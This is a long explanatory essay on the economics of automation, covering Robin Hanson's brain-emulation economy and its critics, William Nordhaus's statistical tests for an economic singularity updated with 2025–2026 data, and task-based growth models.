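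Hanson's model also leaves open who will own capital. If a few people own nearly all of it, average income can rise sharply while most people live on falling wages. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the income from it. Trammell thinks full automation might even lead to more redistribution, because taxing robots does not make them work less. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, which would make it harder for everyone else to get a share.

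## What would an economy run by brain emulations look like?

Hanson's growth models apply to any machine that can do human jobs, however it is built. He thought the most likely such machine was a copy of a human brain. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he asked what would follow if people learned to copy brains before they learned to design minds. He returned to the question in a 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article and in his book *The Age of Em* (2016).

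Hanson calls a copied brain an em, short for emulation, though in 1994 he called it an upload. An em would respond to what it sees and hears much as the original person would, so someone could talk with it and persuade it to do a job.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Making an em takes three technologies. A scanner has to record the type and connections of every cell in a brain. Scientists need a model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. And computers must be fast and cheap enough to run all the cell models together.

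Hanson compares emulating a brain to moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language can do this without understanding how the program works. Similarly, someone who understood single brain cells could copy a brain without knowing how the cells together produce thought. The cell models need not be perfect, because a brain keeps working through small disturbances. Designing a mind from scratch would require knowing how thought works, and Hanson's nine years as an AI researcher had convinced him that this was extremely hard.

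In 2008 Hanson expected good enough scanners and computers within a few decades and thought the cell models might take longer. If the cell models come last, he writes in the book, the change will be a surprise and only a few people will take part, whereas if computers come last, people will see the change coming and many of them can take part.

### Why wages fall to the cost of hardware

The 1994 essay explains the economics through an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have her skills but not her job or possessions, and would owe money for its computer. If lawyers earn enough to repay that loan and still have a life worth living, she may well agree. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until lawyers' pay has fallen to the least she would accept.

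A few uploads who think this way would be enough, perhaps even one, since copies of a single lawyer can fill the whole market. There would then be more contract lawyers than before, most of them copies of the same woman, and many of the original lawyers would be out of work.

Copying also spreads the cost of training across many ems. Hanson told Gizmodo that an em's wage must cover the cost of its hardware, its share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the same type of job. Suppose the hardware costs $2,000 a year, training costs $1 million, and a career lasts ten years. Leaving out interest and the extra payment, an em that covers the whole cost of training must earn $102,000 a year. If 10,000 copies share that cost, each must earn $2,010 a year.

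Skilled work would therefore pay little more than unskilled work. In a passage that Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson concludes that ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than people do now, because lawyers would no longer be expensive. He estimates that nearly all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 people had been scanned and ems had 1,000 useful small adjustments to choose from. In the chapter *Variations*, he adds that wages would then keep falling as computers got cheaper.

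Hanson also expects wages to take a growing share of world income, which seems to contradict the models of full automation in the previous section. They differ partly because he counts ems as workers, whereas machines are capital in those models. Humans earn almost nothing from work in either case.

### A thousand people become most of the workforce

An employer who could copy anyone would have little reason to copy any but the best workers. Hanson expects most ems to descend from about a thousand humans with abilities like those of Olympic medallists or heads of state. He calls all the copies of one person a clan. Billions of ems, perhaps trillions, would live in a few dense, hot cities, where computers and cooling pipes would each take up about half the space.

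Competition would select for attitudes as well as ability. Most ems at any moment would be "spurs," Hanson's term for copies that work on a task for a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson thinks successful ems would see ending as more like forgetting a party after drinking too much, because another copy of them carries on, though many people would regard it as death. A clan that refused to make spurs would pay two or three times as much for the same work.

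Scott Alexander gives an example in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). An employer saves a copy of a surgeon em in the morning, after the em has slept well. When the em gets tired from operating, the employer deletes it and starts again from the rested copy, so the surgeon never needs to sleep again.

### Buying speed

An em on faster hardware thinks faster. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson estimates that ems could run from a million times slower than humans to a million times faster, at a cost proportional to speed. The typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human. A natural height for its robot body, if it used one, would be two millimetres, though most ems would work in virtual reality.

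| Time on an ordinary clock | Time for a typical em |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 83 years |
| 1 to 2 years, the length of the em era | 1,000 to 2,000 years |

Distance would matter more. A signal takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back at the speed of light, which feels like a tenth of a second to a typical em. Hanson estimates that virtual meetings would be comfortable only up to about that distance. Trips to other planets would take far too long, so his scenario stays on Earth.

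An em economy would grow faster mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make other machines, the effect that raised growth so sharply in Hanson's 1998 model. The speed of the ems is not the main cause. When cost is proportional to speed, one em at double speed costs as much as two at normal speed, so fast ems are just another way to buy labour.

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every month. He bases this partly on his sequence of growth modes and partly on the fact that factories today take about one to three months to produce machines equal in mass and quality to the ones they contain. After a year of monthly doublings, output would be 4,096 times as large. To a typical em, though, the economy would seem to grow about 0.8 percent a year, which is slower than people are used to now.

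A reader of Caplan's review asked what all this output would be. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to exist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. He expects the em era to end after a year or two and does not claim to know what would follow.

### Humans in retirement

Ordinary humans would quickly have to retire, Hanson says in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016). As a group, they could afford to, because they would have owned the land, shares and patents from which the em economy grew. If someone's $10,000 of investments doubled every month along with the economy, they would be worth about $41 million after a year. Hanson expects humans' share of all wealth to shrink, so their average return would be lower, but still enormous.

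This depends on owning something before the change begins, and Hanson thinks the change might take only five years. In 1994 he suggested that people sell part of their future wages in exchange for shares in mutual funds. He also preferred taxing uploads to banning them, with the money going to those who would otherwise lose. He concedes in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

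It also depends on ems respecting human property. Hanson argues that ems would use the same courts and banks as humans, so an attack on human savings would threaten ems' savings too. Retired ems, like humans, would also be slow and vulnerable. By analogy, he says short people don't rise up to kill tall people, partly because they might be next. He therefore advised against segregating uploads or treating them as property.

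Caplan (2016), a fellow economist at George Mason, pointed out that ems would have many chances to change their minds. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, he put the chance at around 40 percent per human year. That figure assumes about 100 generations per human year. With 25-year generations at the typical em speed, there would be 40, and the chance would be 18 percent. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that he offered only "a reasonable hope" and can say little about what happens to humans after the era ends, a period that would include nearly all of the retirement of most people alive at the time.

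### Would AI arrive first?

Hanson's scenario depends on ems arriving well before other AI can do the same work. To support this, he asked AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience how far their field had come in that time. In a talk, also called *The Age of Em*, he says they typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way to human abilities. At that pace, AI would take two to four centuries to match humans. Hanson expected ems within about a century, so AI would be less than halfway there when they arrived.

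Alexander thought Hanson applied a double standard. Hanson set aside surveys in which hundreds of AI researchers predicted human-level AI in less than 50 years, and used informal conversations instead. Yet for the date of emulation he relied on a few enthusiastic futurists and apparently asked no neuroscientists. Alexander also noted that engineers usually succeed without copying biology, as the Wright brothers did with an aeroplane that didn't flap its wings.

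Ems might also bring AI sooner by working on it. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson discusses the claim that a million excellent em researchers, each running a million times faster than a human, would make progress a hundred billion times faster. He thinks this ignores diminishing returns to research. He also says that much of the em economy's growth would come simply from making more ems. If half the growth came from this, the economy would double twice for each step of innovation. It would then double twenty times during ten more steps towards human-level AI, which would take 20 months at one doubling a month. But the book's evidence for diminishing returns was a study of farm research, which Alexander found a weak basis for a claim about AI.

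So far, events have favoured Alexander. Companies have trained AI systems that already do many kinds of mental work, while nobody has emulated a human brain. Scientists have made progress in mapping brains, publishing the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024 and a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with roughly half a billion synapses, in 2025. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

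A map of the brain's wiring is also not enough to emulate it. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but when Alexander wrote his review 30 years later, the leading simulation project was still reluctant to claim that its model much resembled a living worm. This fits Hanson's guess that cell models would take the longest to develop. Ems may still arrive, but if AI already does most jobs cheaply by then, few employers will need them.

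### Would ems still be like people?

Alexander doubted that ems would remain human enough to fall in love and take holidays. An employer could give an em the equivalent of a stimulant without harming a body, or control the part of its brain that produces pleasure. The em might then want to think only about its task.

Hanson replies that brains are too complex for people to redesign, so ems would get only limited adjustments and would be unlikely to lose any major human ability. But an em world would also be ideal for brain research, because scientists could run thousands of experiments on identical copies and restore a copy whenever an experiment went wrong. In 1994 Hanson had already written that somebody would probably use drugs or even torture to change uploads' values if that worked. He hoped that human values were already varied enough to make this unnecessary. That hope seems weak,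 because even a small gain in productivity would let an altered em replace its rivals.

Caplan thought employers would not need to alter ems, because they would copy the most "robot-like" people and treat the copies as slaves, threatening them with pain. Unlike free workers, who would quit if treated this way, ems could not leave. His examples of work done under threat included Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed.

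Hanson answers that threats work mainly for routine physical labour, and that the most productive people today do not work out of fear. He also sees little profit in slavery when a free em earns barely more than its upkeep. His historical claims are less secure. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called some statements in Hanson's summary of the research simply wrong. Hanson had also once been closer to Caplan's view. In 2008 he wrote that if docile minds were the most productive, the robot world might consist mainly of copies of a few very docile people.

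Caplan first said that at least 90 percent of the book's details would be wrong if ems were robot-like slaves. In *Hanson's Predictions*, he checked five random pages and lowered this to 80 percent. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 12 disagreements in 19 usable judgments, or 63 percent, and attributed six of the 12 to the robot-like premise. The book's core economic claims don't depend on that premise because, as Hanson argues in *My Questions For Bryan*, easy copying lowers wages and speeds up growth whatever personalities the ems have.

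### Could anything keep wages up?

Hanson says his wage argument holds only if enough ems are willing to copy themselves and ems do not organize to limit competition. The first condition is easy to meet, because a few willing ems can multiply until they outnumber those who refuse.

The second is less certain. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some clans of copies might jointly limit their numbers to keep prices up, as a software company does when it charges far more than a copy costs to make. A clan with a rare skill could do this until another clan learned the skill. With a thousand clans that learn quickly, few such monopolies would last long, but if only a dozen clans were any good, they might cooperate.

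Governments could also restrict copying or set a minimum wage. Hanson accepts that these measures could raise wages, but limiting copying would need strong worldwide coordination and close surveillance, since any country that allowed cheap ems would grow much faster than the rest. He could have given more weight to partial coordination. If only a few countries could make the necessary chips, for example, they could restrict copying without a world government.

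### Doubling every month

Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". Hanson had supported it by citing 3D printers that can make half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. Caplan replied that a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, natural resources and any crucial task that ems do badly. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate, and later said he expected them to add a few percentage points of growth a year.

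Hanson pointed out that farming and industry must have faced similar obstacles, which people eventually overcame. The first city or nation to remove the obstacles could quickly dominate the others. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he adds that Caplan seems to accept that standard growth models can predict much faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers.

That supports fast growth but not a particular speed. A printer or machine shop buys its metal, chips and electricity from elsewhere, so the economy can double in a month only if mines, chip factories and power stations double too. *The Industrial Explosion*, a more recent analysis, estimates that with today's physical technology and all mental work automated, robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. Output would then double in a year, whereas doubling every month would multiply it by 4,096. That annual growth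 rate would still be five times Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, and far higher than Caplan expects.

### How much detail can a forecast support?

The book covers the swear words, love lives and plumbing of the em era. To show that such forecasting is possible, Hanson cites a review of a thousand technology forecasts, which found that they did better than chance even 10 to 25 years ahead. He also cites John Watkins, an engineer who made predictions in 1900 about the coming century. Alexander objects that most successful forecasts were simple numbers over a few decades. He judges only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. The failed predictions included strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X or Q.

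Hanson puts the odds that his forecast is completely accurate below one in a thousand, according to an interview in Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. But he claims that his analysis will usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent overall. If the analysis were useless whenever the assumptions failed, these figures would imply about a one in three chance that the assumptions hold, which now looks much too high because AI is so far ahead of emulation.

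Another weakness of Hanson's method is that he usually predicts that competition will lead ems to whatever is most efficient. That assumption is more reliable for predicting wages than customs. Watkins, for example, wrongly predicted that English would drop three letters because he thought they were inefficient.

### From ems to AI workers

Much of the economics applies to any worker that can be copied, not only to brain emulations. A company can train an AI system once and spread the cost over many copies. Competition pushes the price of their work towards the cost of computing. A few of the best systems can do most of the work, as a few clans of emulations would, and buyers can pay more for faster answers. Ownership again determines which humans benefit. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* likewise says that people could live on dividends, welfare or charity if wages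 collapsed.

Today's AI could replace workers more gradually than ems would. Ems would have nearly the same strengths as people, so Hanson expected them to take over most jobs almost immediately when they became cheap enough. He told MIT IDE that when machines are very different from humans, humans and machines can more plausibly each keep many jobs that they do better. Today's AI is different in this way, since it may be far better than people at one task and worse at another that seems just as easy.

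AI workers also don't need to be paid wages. An em that earns a little more than its upkeep can save, own property and retire, whereas the income from an AI system goes to its owner. Humans would therefore lose one of the protections Hanson describes, because there would be no retired machines that shared their interest in keeping savings secure. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, summarizes a bleaker scenario with many competing AIs, in which humans might live in poverty and the AIs might be much like slaves, selected to like their situation.

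## Do economic statistics show a singularity approaching?

Hanson described an economy in which machines already do most of the work. Nordhaus asked whether American economic statistics show any movement towards such an economy. He built a growth model that ends in a singularity, worked out which measurable quantities should change as it approaches, and checked whether they had.

### One paper in three versions

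In the first version, from September 2015, Nordhaus ran seven tests, one on what consumers buy and six on how firms produce. Five were negative and two were positive. In the January 2017 revision, he replaced the tests on wages and the prices of capital goods with tests on the elasticity of substitution and errors in official figures. He also stopped treating consumer demand as a possible source of a singularity. The two positive results stayed the same.

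Nordhaus published the final version in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. In the introduction, which Climateer Invest's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, he calls his conclusion tentative and says the tests can give early warning of a singularity. Some of his data were already old, as the capital stock spreadsheet in *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021) dates from June 2014.

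### Why cheap computing is not enough

The cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. Many computer scientists took this as a sign of a coming singularity, but Nordhaus points out that it need not affect total growth. Consumers need food as well as information, and firms also need labour, energy and materials.

An industry's effect on total growth depends on its share of the economy and how fast it improves. If information makes up 2 percent of the economy and improves by 10 percent a year, it adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. If its share rises to 50 percent, it adds 5 points, and if its share shrinks to 0.2 percent, it adds 0.02 points. Whether the share rises or shrinks depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, both in what people consume and in how firms produce.

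### What consumers buy

To study consumption, Nordhaus imagines an economy with two goods, information and handicrafts. Productivity rises by 10 percent a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, so information gets steadily cheaper. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts then grows each year by:

(elasticity of substitution − 1) × difference in productivity growth

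With an elasticity of 1.25, the information industry's share of consumption grows by 0.25 × 10, or 2.5 percent a year. Nordhaus compares this with computers, whose share was about 2.0 percent in 2000. Growing at 2.5 percent a year, it would reach 2.6 percent after a decade, almost exactly the actual figure. But this increase would raise the growth of total consumption by only about 0.06 percentage points over the decade. However far the shift went, total growth could never exceed the information industry's 10 percent.

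With an elasticity below one, spending moves towards handicrafts and growth slows. This Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, is also important in later models of automation.

Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in official data on 89 categories of consumption, some of which go back to 1929. He compared the change in each category's relative price with the change in its share of spending. Between 1929 and 2012, when a category's relative price rose by 10 percent, its share typically rose by about 4 percent. That implies an elasticity of demand of roughly 0.56, although only 48 categories have data for the whole period. For 1990 to 2013 the estimate is about 1.17, but it is too imprecise to show that demand has become elastic.

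Spending patterns also varied among information products. Between 1990 and 2012, the relative price of information equipment fell by an average of 21 percent and its share of spending rose. Video equipment also got cheaper, by 11 percent, but its share fell.

Nordhaus estimates that these shifts slow consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In the 2015 version, he calculates this for 12 industries with reliable data. Most of the slowdown comes from motor fuel, which people keep buying when the price goes up. Without fuel, the slowdown is only 0.015 points. So consumer demand has slowed growth slightly rather than sped it up.

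### How growth runs away in Nordhaus's model

The production side can do much more, because people can use information to produce more information capital. Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour L and information capital K, which improves in quality at a steady rate. If A is its quality, A × K is effective capital. With a CES production function, income divides between the two inputs as follows:

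capital's share / labour's share = constant × (A × K / L)^ρ

As before, ρ is 1 − 1/elasticity. With an elasticity of 1.25, ρ is 0.2, so a tenfold rise in effective capital per worker raises the ratio of capital income to labor income by 58 percent. With an elasticity of 0.8, ρ is −0.25, and the same rise cuts the ratio by 44 percent. As machines improve, capital's share of income therefore heads towards 100 percent with the higher elasticity and towards zero with the lower one.

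These shares also determine growth:

growth of output = capital's share × (growth of A + growth of K) + labour's share × growth of L

If capital's share falls to zero, only the last term remains. The economy then grows at the same rate as the workforce, and income per person stops rising, however quickly computers improve.

If capital's share approaches 100 percent, output becomes proportional to effective capital, and each unit of capital produces 10 percent more every year. If a unit of capital produces half a unit of output in the first year and people save 20 percent of output, saving adds 10 percent to the capital stock that year. The same saving rate adds 26 percent a year after ten years and 67 percent after twenty. The growth rate therefore has no upper limit, even though the quality of capital never improves faster than 10 percent a year. Output stays finite at every date, so this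 is a Type I explosion.

Nordhaus simulated the model with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 percent a year. After about 70 years, growth exceeds 200 percent a year, the top of his chart. It takes this long because capital's share of income rises slowly. As a rough calculation, if effective capital grows 15 percent a year faster than labour, the ratio of capital's share to labour's rises by only 3 percent a year. At that rate, capital's share takes about 70 years to rise from one third to 80 percent, or somewhat less if capital growth speeds up.

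Wages also soar, growing 200 percent a year in year 80, but labour's share of income shrinks. Nordhaus compares workers' income to crumbs from a growing mountain of cake. With this elasticity, wages are proportional to output per worker to the power of 0.8, so if output per worker rises a thousandfold, wages rise about 250-fold and labour's share falls from two thirds to 17 percent.

This favorable result for wages depends on treating all workers as alike. If machines replace unskilled workers perfectly and skilled workers only partly, unskilled wages fall along with the price of capital, while skilled wages rise sharply. Nordhaus cites the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people who could add several columns of figures at once. Firms paid well for this talent until calculating machines made it worthless. He also considers the reverse case, in which computers replace doctors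 and professors, who then have to take the remaining unskilled jobs.

Nordhaus is less worried about physical limits than Roodman is. He concludes that miniaturization can overcome limits on energy and materials. The ENIAC, an early electronic computer, needed about ten trillion times as much power for each calculation as a desktop computer does now. His conclusion has held for computing, but it is less convincing for food, housing or steel.

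### The six production tests

The model predicts changes that should show up in national statistics before growth explodes. In 2017 Nordhaus looked for these changes in American data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | close to one, with estimates on both sides | ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | total factor productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | negative |
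| Rising capital share of income | up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | positive |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | capital per unit of output fell 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990, 10.1% in 2012 | positive |
| Faster productivity growth outside information technology | no general acceleration in 1987–2014 | negative |

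The elasticity test is the most important in theory but also the hardest to carry out. If capital per worker and capital's share of income both rise, that could mean the elasticity is above one, or that new technology has favoured capital. Nordhaus's main estimate for 1948 to 2014 is 1.08 if he assumes technology has no lasting bias towards capital and 0.66 if he allows for one. The earlier studies he reviews also disagree, with one estimating about 1.25 and another, on American manufacturing, 0.7.

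Nordhaus finds an elasticity above one for information capital alone over the whole period since 1929. Between 2000 and 2015, however, it was about 0.6 for computers but still 1.25 for software. Computers got cheaper so quickly that firms spent a smaller share of their capital on them despite buying many more.

The last test is whether official statistics miss rapid progress. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued that productivity was exploding in ways statisticians did not know how to measure. Nordhaus looked for this in industries that use computers. If statisticians underrated the computers that airlines buy, for example, airlines would seem to produce more from the same inputs, and their measured total factor productivity would grow faster. He found no such general pattern. Even among makers of computers and electronics, productivity growth fell from 11.0 percent a year before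 2000 to 4.5 percent afterwards.

This test does not cover progress in goods that people buy for themselves. Nordhaus estimates that consumers' purchases of information technology are about 2.5 percent of GDP. He calculates that if statisticians missed 10 percentage points of improvement a year in these products, they would understate total productivity growth by 0.025 points. But 10 percent of 2.5 percent is 0.25 points, ten times as much. An understatement of 0.25 points would equal a quarter of the growth recorded for 2000 to 2014. That would matter for judging the productivity slowdown, but it could not hide anything close to a singularity.

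### Extrapolating to 2100

For the two positive tests, Nordhaus estimated how far away the singularity would be. In his simulation, growth crosses 20 percent a year when capital's share of income crosses 80 percent. The actual share was around 40 percent in 2015, and he estimated by regression that it rises by 0.47 percentage points a year. At that rate, the remaining 40 points would take about 85 years, which gives a date of 2100, with a margin he puts at 20 years either way.

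That margin looks too narrow, and Nordhaus calls the exercise primitive. If the trend starts in 1990 instead of 2000, capital's share rose by only about 0.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would not reach 80 percent until after 2200.

The share of information capital gives a later date. In the table, information capital includes information-processing equipment and intellectual property such as software and research. Its share of all capital grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1960 and 2012. At that rate, it would reach 80 percent around 2150. At the slower pace since 1990, reaching 80 percent would take more than four centuries.

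The first of these extrapolations also doesn't match the model. The 80 percent threshold comes from a simulation in which all capital improves by 10 percent a year, but most actual capital consists of buildings and other assets that improve slowly. If capital's share of income reached 80 percent because owners of houses and offices collected higher rents, there would be no reason to expect faster growth.

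### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Nordhaus invited others to keep running the tests. Two of them are easy to update from official figures.

Productivity growth has still not accelerated. Output per hour rose 2.1 percent in 2025, according to official figures in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, and by the same amount in the year to the third quarter of 2026. *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* gives an average of 2.0 percent a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2025. All three rates are below the 2.5 percent average for 1948 to 2013.

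Productivity growth can look much more dramatic in a single quarter. In the third quarter of 2025 it reached an annual rate of 4.9 percent, which The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* reported alongside heavy business investment in AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put the next quarter's rate at 2.8 percent, which the bureau later cut to 1.8. The rate was 1.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported 3.6 percent for the third. Because quarterly rates vary and are revised this much, one or two good quarters are poor evidence of a new trend.

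These figures measure output per hour, whereas Nordhaus used total factor productivity. Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, so it would probably be among the first figures to respond to an AI investment boom, but it has hardly responded so far.

The income test has become more positive. Workers' share of business output has reached 52.8 percent, the lowest in a series that goes back to 1947 (Nordqvist, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, 2026). On a broader measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of gross domestic income, the total income from the country's production (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

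These records have not moved Nordhaus's projected date any earlier. Since early 2000, the share of business output that does not go to workers has risen from 36.1 to 47.2 percent, or 0.42 percentage points a year, which is close to the trend he had already found. If that rate continues, capital's share will reach 80 percent around 2104. Starting from the broader measure and using his rate of 0.47 points a year gives 2089, though the non-worker share in that measure includes taxes on production, which go to the government.

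### Why has labour's share fallen?

If better machines explained the whole fall in labour's share, productivity should have grown faster. The ratio of capital's share to labour's has risen by 58 percent since 2000. In Nordhaus's model, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, that rise requires a tenfold increase in effective capital per worker, which would have multiplied output per hour by 2.6. Output per hour has grown by 2 percent a year, a factor of only 1.7 over the period. To match both figures, the elasticity would need to be about 1.6, which is higher than any estimate for capital and labour that Nordhaus reports. Something else has probably pushed labour's share down as well.

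Market power is one possible explanation for the rise. Firms that face less competition can charge more above cost, which raises profits without any change in technology. Another possible explanation is measurement. Nordhaus counts depreciation, mineral royalties and some of what self-employed people earn by their own work as capital income. His figures for the whole economy also include housing. He therefore treats his estimate of the rise as an upper limit.

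Inflation may explain part of the latest fall in labour's share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026, but fell at a rate of 3.3 percent after adjustment for consumer prices. Wages often take time to catch up with prices, and until they do, labour's share can fall even if machines aren't replacing workers.

Pay also fell by 0.1 percent over the full year, after inflation. This counts against Nordhaus's kind of singularity, in which wages grow almost as fast as output. He dropped the wage test in 2017, but it still helps separate his model from others in which labour's share falls. Stagnant pay and a falling labour share fit a rise in profits or, if the trend went much further, Hanson's model of machines that replace people perfectly.

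### Could an investment boom change the capital stock?

The quarterly productivity figures do not cover the size or make-up of the capital stock, but a simple calculation suggests that even a large AI boom would change its make-up slowly. Suppose private capital is worth two and a half years of output. If firms spent an extra 1 percent of GDP a year on computers and software, beyond replacing what wears out, information capital's share of the stock would rise by roughly 0.4 points a year. Starting from 10 percent, it would take about 175 years to reach 80 percent. An extra 5 percent of GDP would cut this to about 35 years.

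Computers lose their value within a few years, so firms have to keep spending heavily just to maintain a larger stock. A boom of only a few years could therefore raise information capital's share for a while and then leave it close to where it started.

This also shows a weakness of the test. Computer prices fall so fast that computers' share of the value of all capital can stay small while the work they do multiplies. The test measures how much firms have invested in information, and only indirectly what they can do with it.

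### Hanson's challenge

Hanson responded to the first version of the paper in 2015, in the Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model*. He pointed out that four of the six production tests came out with the wrong sign, and that the best estimates of the elasticity were also below one. He still praised Nordhaus for setting a good standard by stating a model clearly enough for data to count against it, and asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model of a singularity that fits the data better.

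Fitting past data is not enough to support a singularity model, because an ordinary model with no singularity fits the last half-century well. A better singularity model would have to fit the same steady growth and explain why it should end. Hanson's 1998 model does this to some extent, because machine workers have no effect in it until they become cheap enough to hire.

### Would there be a warning?

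Nordhaus thinks that people would see a singularity coming and have time to decide how society should respond. They would in his model, because capital's share of income rises for decades before growth gets very fast. But in the basic version of Hanson's model, income shares stay constant and growth remains ordinary until machine workers become profitable, so Nordhaus's tests would be negative up to the year of the change.

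Gradual automation would give some warning, though perhaps not much. In Hanson's job-by-job model and the most extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, much of the change can happen within a few years. If labour's share fell by several points a year, quarterly statistics would show it clearly, but governments would have little time to react.

Nordhaus's prediction of a long warning also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour stays constant. He concedes there is no reason why it should. If AI learned to do many jobs that only people can do now, it could suddenly become much easier to replace labour with capital, and past trends in income shares would be of little help. The table shows how long capital's share would take to rise from today's 47 percent to 80 percent if effective capital grew 15 percent a year faster than labour.

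| Elasticity of substitution | Years until capital's share reaches 80 percent |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 5 | 12 to 13 |
| perfect replacement | 10 |

A forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, includes a similar range of views. One participant took the tests as real evidence against a singularity soon and put the chance of one by 2100 below half, but still gave some weight to an early date. They also thought Nordhaus had used a little short-term data and strong assumptions about how technology develops. Another compared the paper with Roodman's work, which fits a single quantity over a much longer period and explains less about causes. Neither method can rule out a change without precedent in its data.

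The tests show fairly clearly that the gradual singularity in Nordhaus's model had not begun to affect American productivity by late 2026. They provide much less evidence about whether AI could cause a sharper change in 2035.

Interest rates might give an earlier signal, because they depend on what people expect. In Hanson's supply equation, investors who expect consumption to grow by 20 percent a year demand a return of about 23 percent. If many of them expected this within a decade or two, long-term interest rates should rise well before output did. In Nordhaus's accelerating case, each unit of capital produces more every year. His equations therefore imply that the return on capital should rise without limit as a singularity approaches, although he writes that it would fall to zero. Interest rates would still reflect only investors' beliefs, which could be wrong.

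### What the model leaves out

Nordhaus's model has no research sector. The quality of capital improves by 10 percent a year regardless of the rest of the economy, so AI cannot speed up invention. If AI did most research, technology could improve faster and faster even while capital's share of income was far below 80 percent. Only the productivity tests could detect this acceleration, and only after the new technology had spread through the economy.

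Nordhaus's model also doesn't distinguish between tasks. It uses a single elasticity for everything from adding up figures to nursing, although machines may replace people completely in one task and not at all in another. Nordhaus discusses a possible race in which machines take over old tasks while people invent new ones, and he expects superintelligent machines to win because they would also do the automating. But his equations leave this race out. Machines could steadily take over one task after another while the average elasticity stayed near one, and the average would then be a poor guide to what happens when they reach the last tasks.

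## How can automation advance for two centuries while growth stays steady?

A task model can describe machines taking over one job after another, which a single elasticity cannot do. Output in such a model requires many tasks, and automation means that capital takes over a task from labour. The simplest task model predicts that growth should have sped up as automation spread, so economists had to explain why it did not.

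### One task at a time

In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1998) asked why only some countries adopt inventions that save labour but need more capital. Replacing workers with machines is profitable only where wages are high, so productive countries adopt the machines and pull further ahead. *Machines as Engines of Growth*, a later paper, points out that the 1998 article was about differences between countries. The growth formula that economists now associate with Zeira comes from a simplified version of his model by Aghion and colleagues.

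In that version, tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, so each task takes a fixed share of spending no matter how cheap it gets. If machines do a fraction α of the tasks, weighted by importance, α is also capital's share of income. As in the Solow model, output per worker grows in the long run at g / (1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, growth is 1.5 percent with a third of tasks automated, 3 percent with two thirds and 10 percent with nine tenths.

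American growth and capital's share of income were both roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. Zeira's formula implies that α barely changed over that time, yet machines clearly took over a great deal of work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Under the formula, that increase should have multiplied growth by 3.5.

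Zeira accepts the criticism. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, write that the 1998 model wrongly implies that labour's share of income falls to zero. The model also allows no total factor productivity growth, because all its growth comes from additional capital.

### New tasks for people

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed one answer in 2016. In their model, researchers can either automate an old task or invent a new one for people to do, and new tasks replace old ones. Suppose there are 90 tasks and machines do 30 of them. If machines take over ten more while ten new human tasks replace ten old ones that machines did, machines still do 30 of the 90, so both α and the growth rate stay the same.

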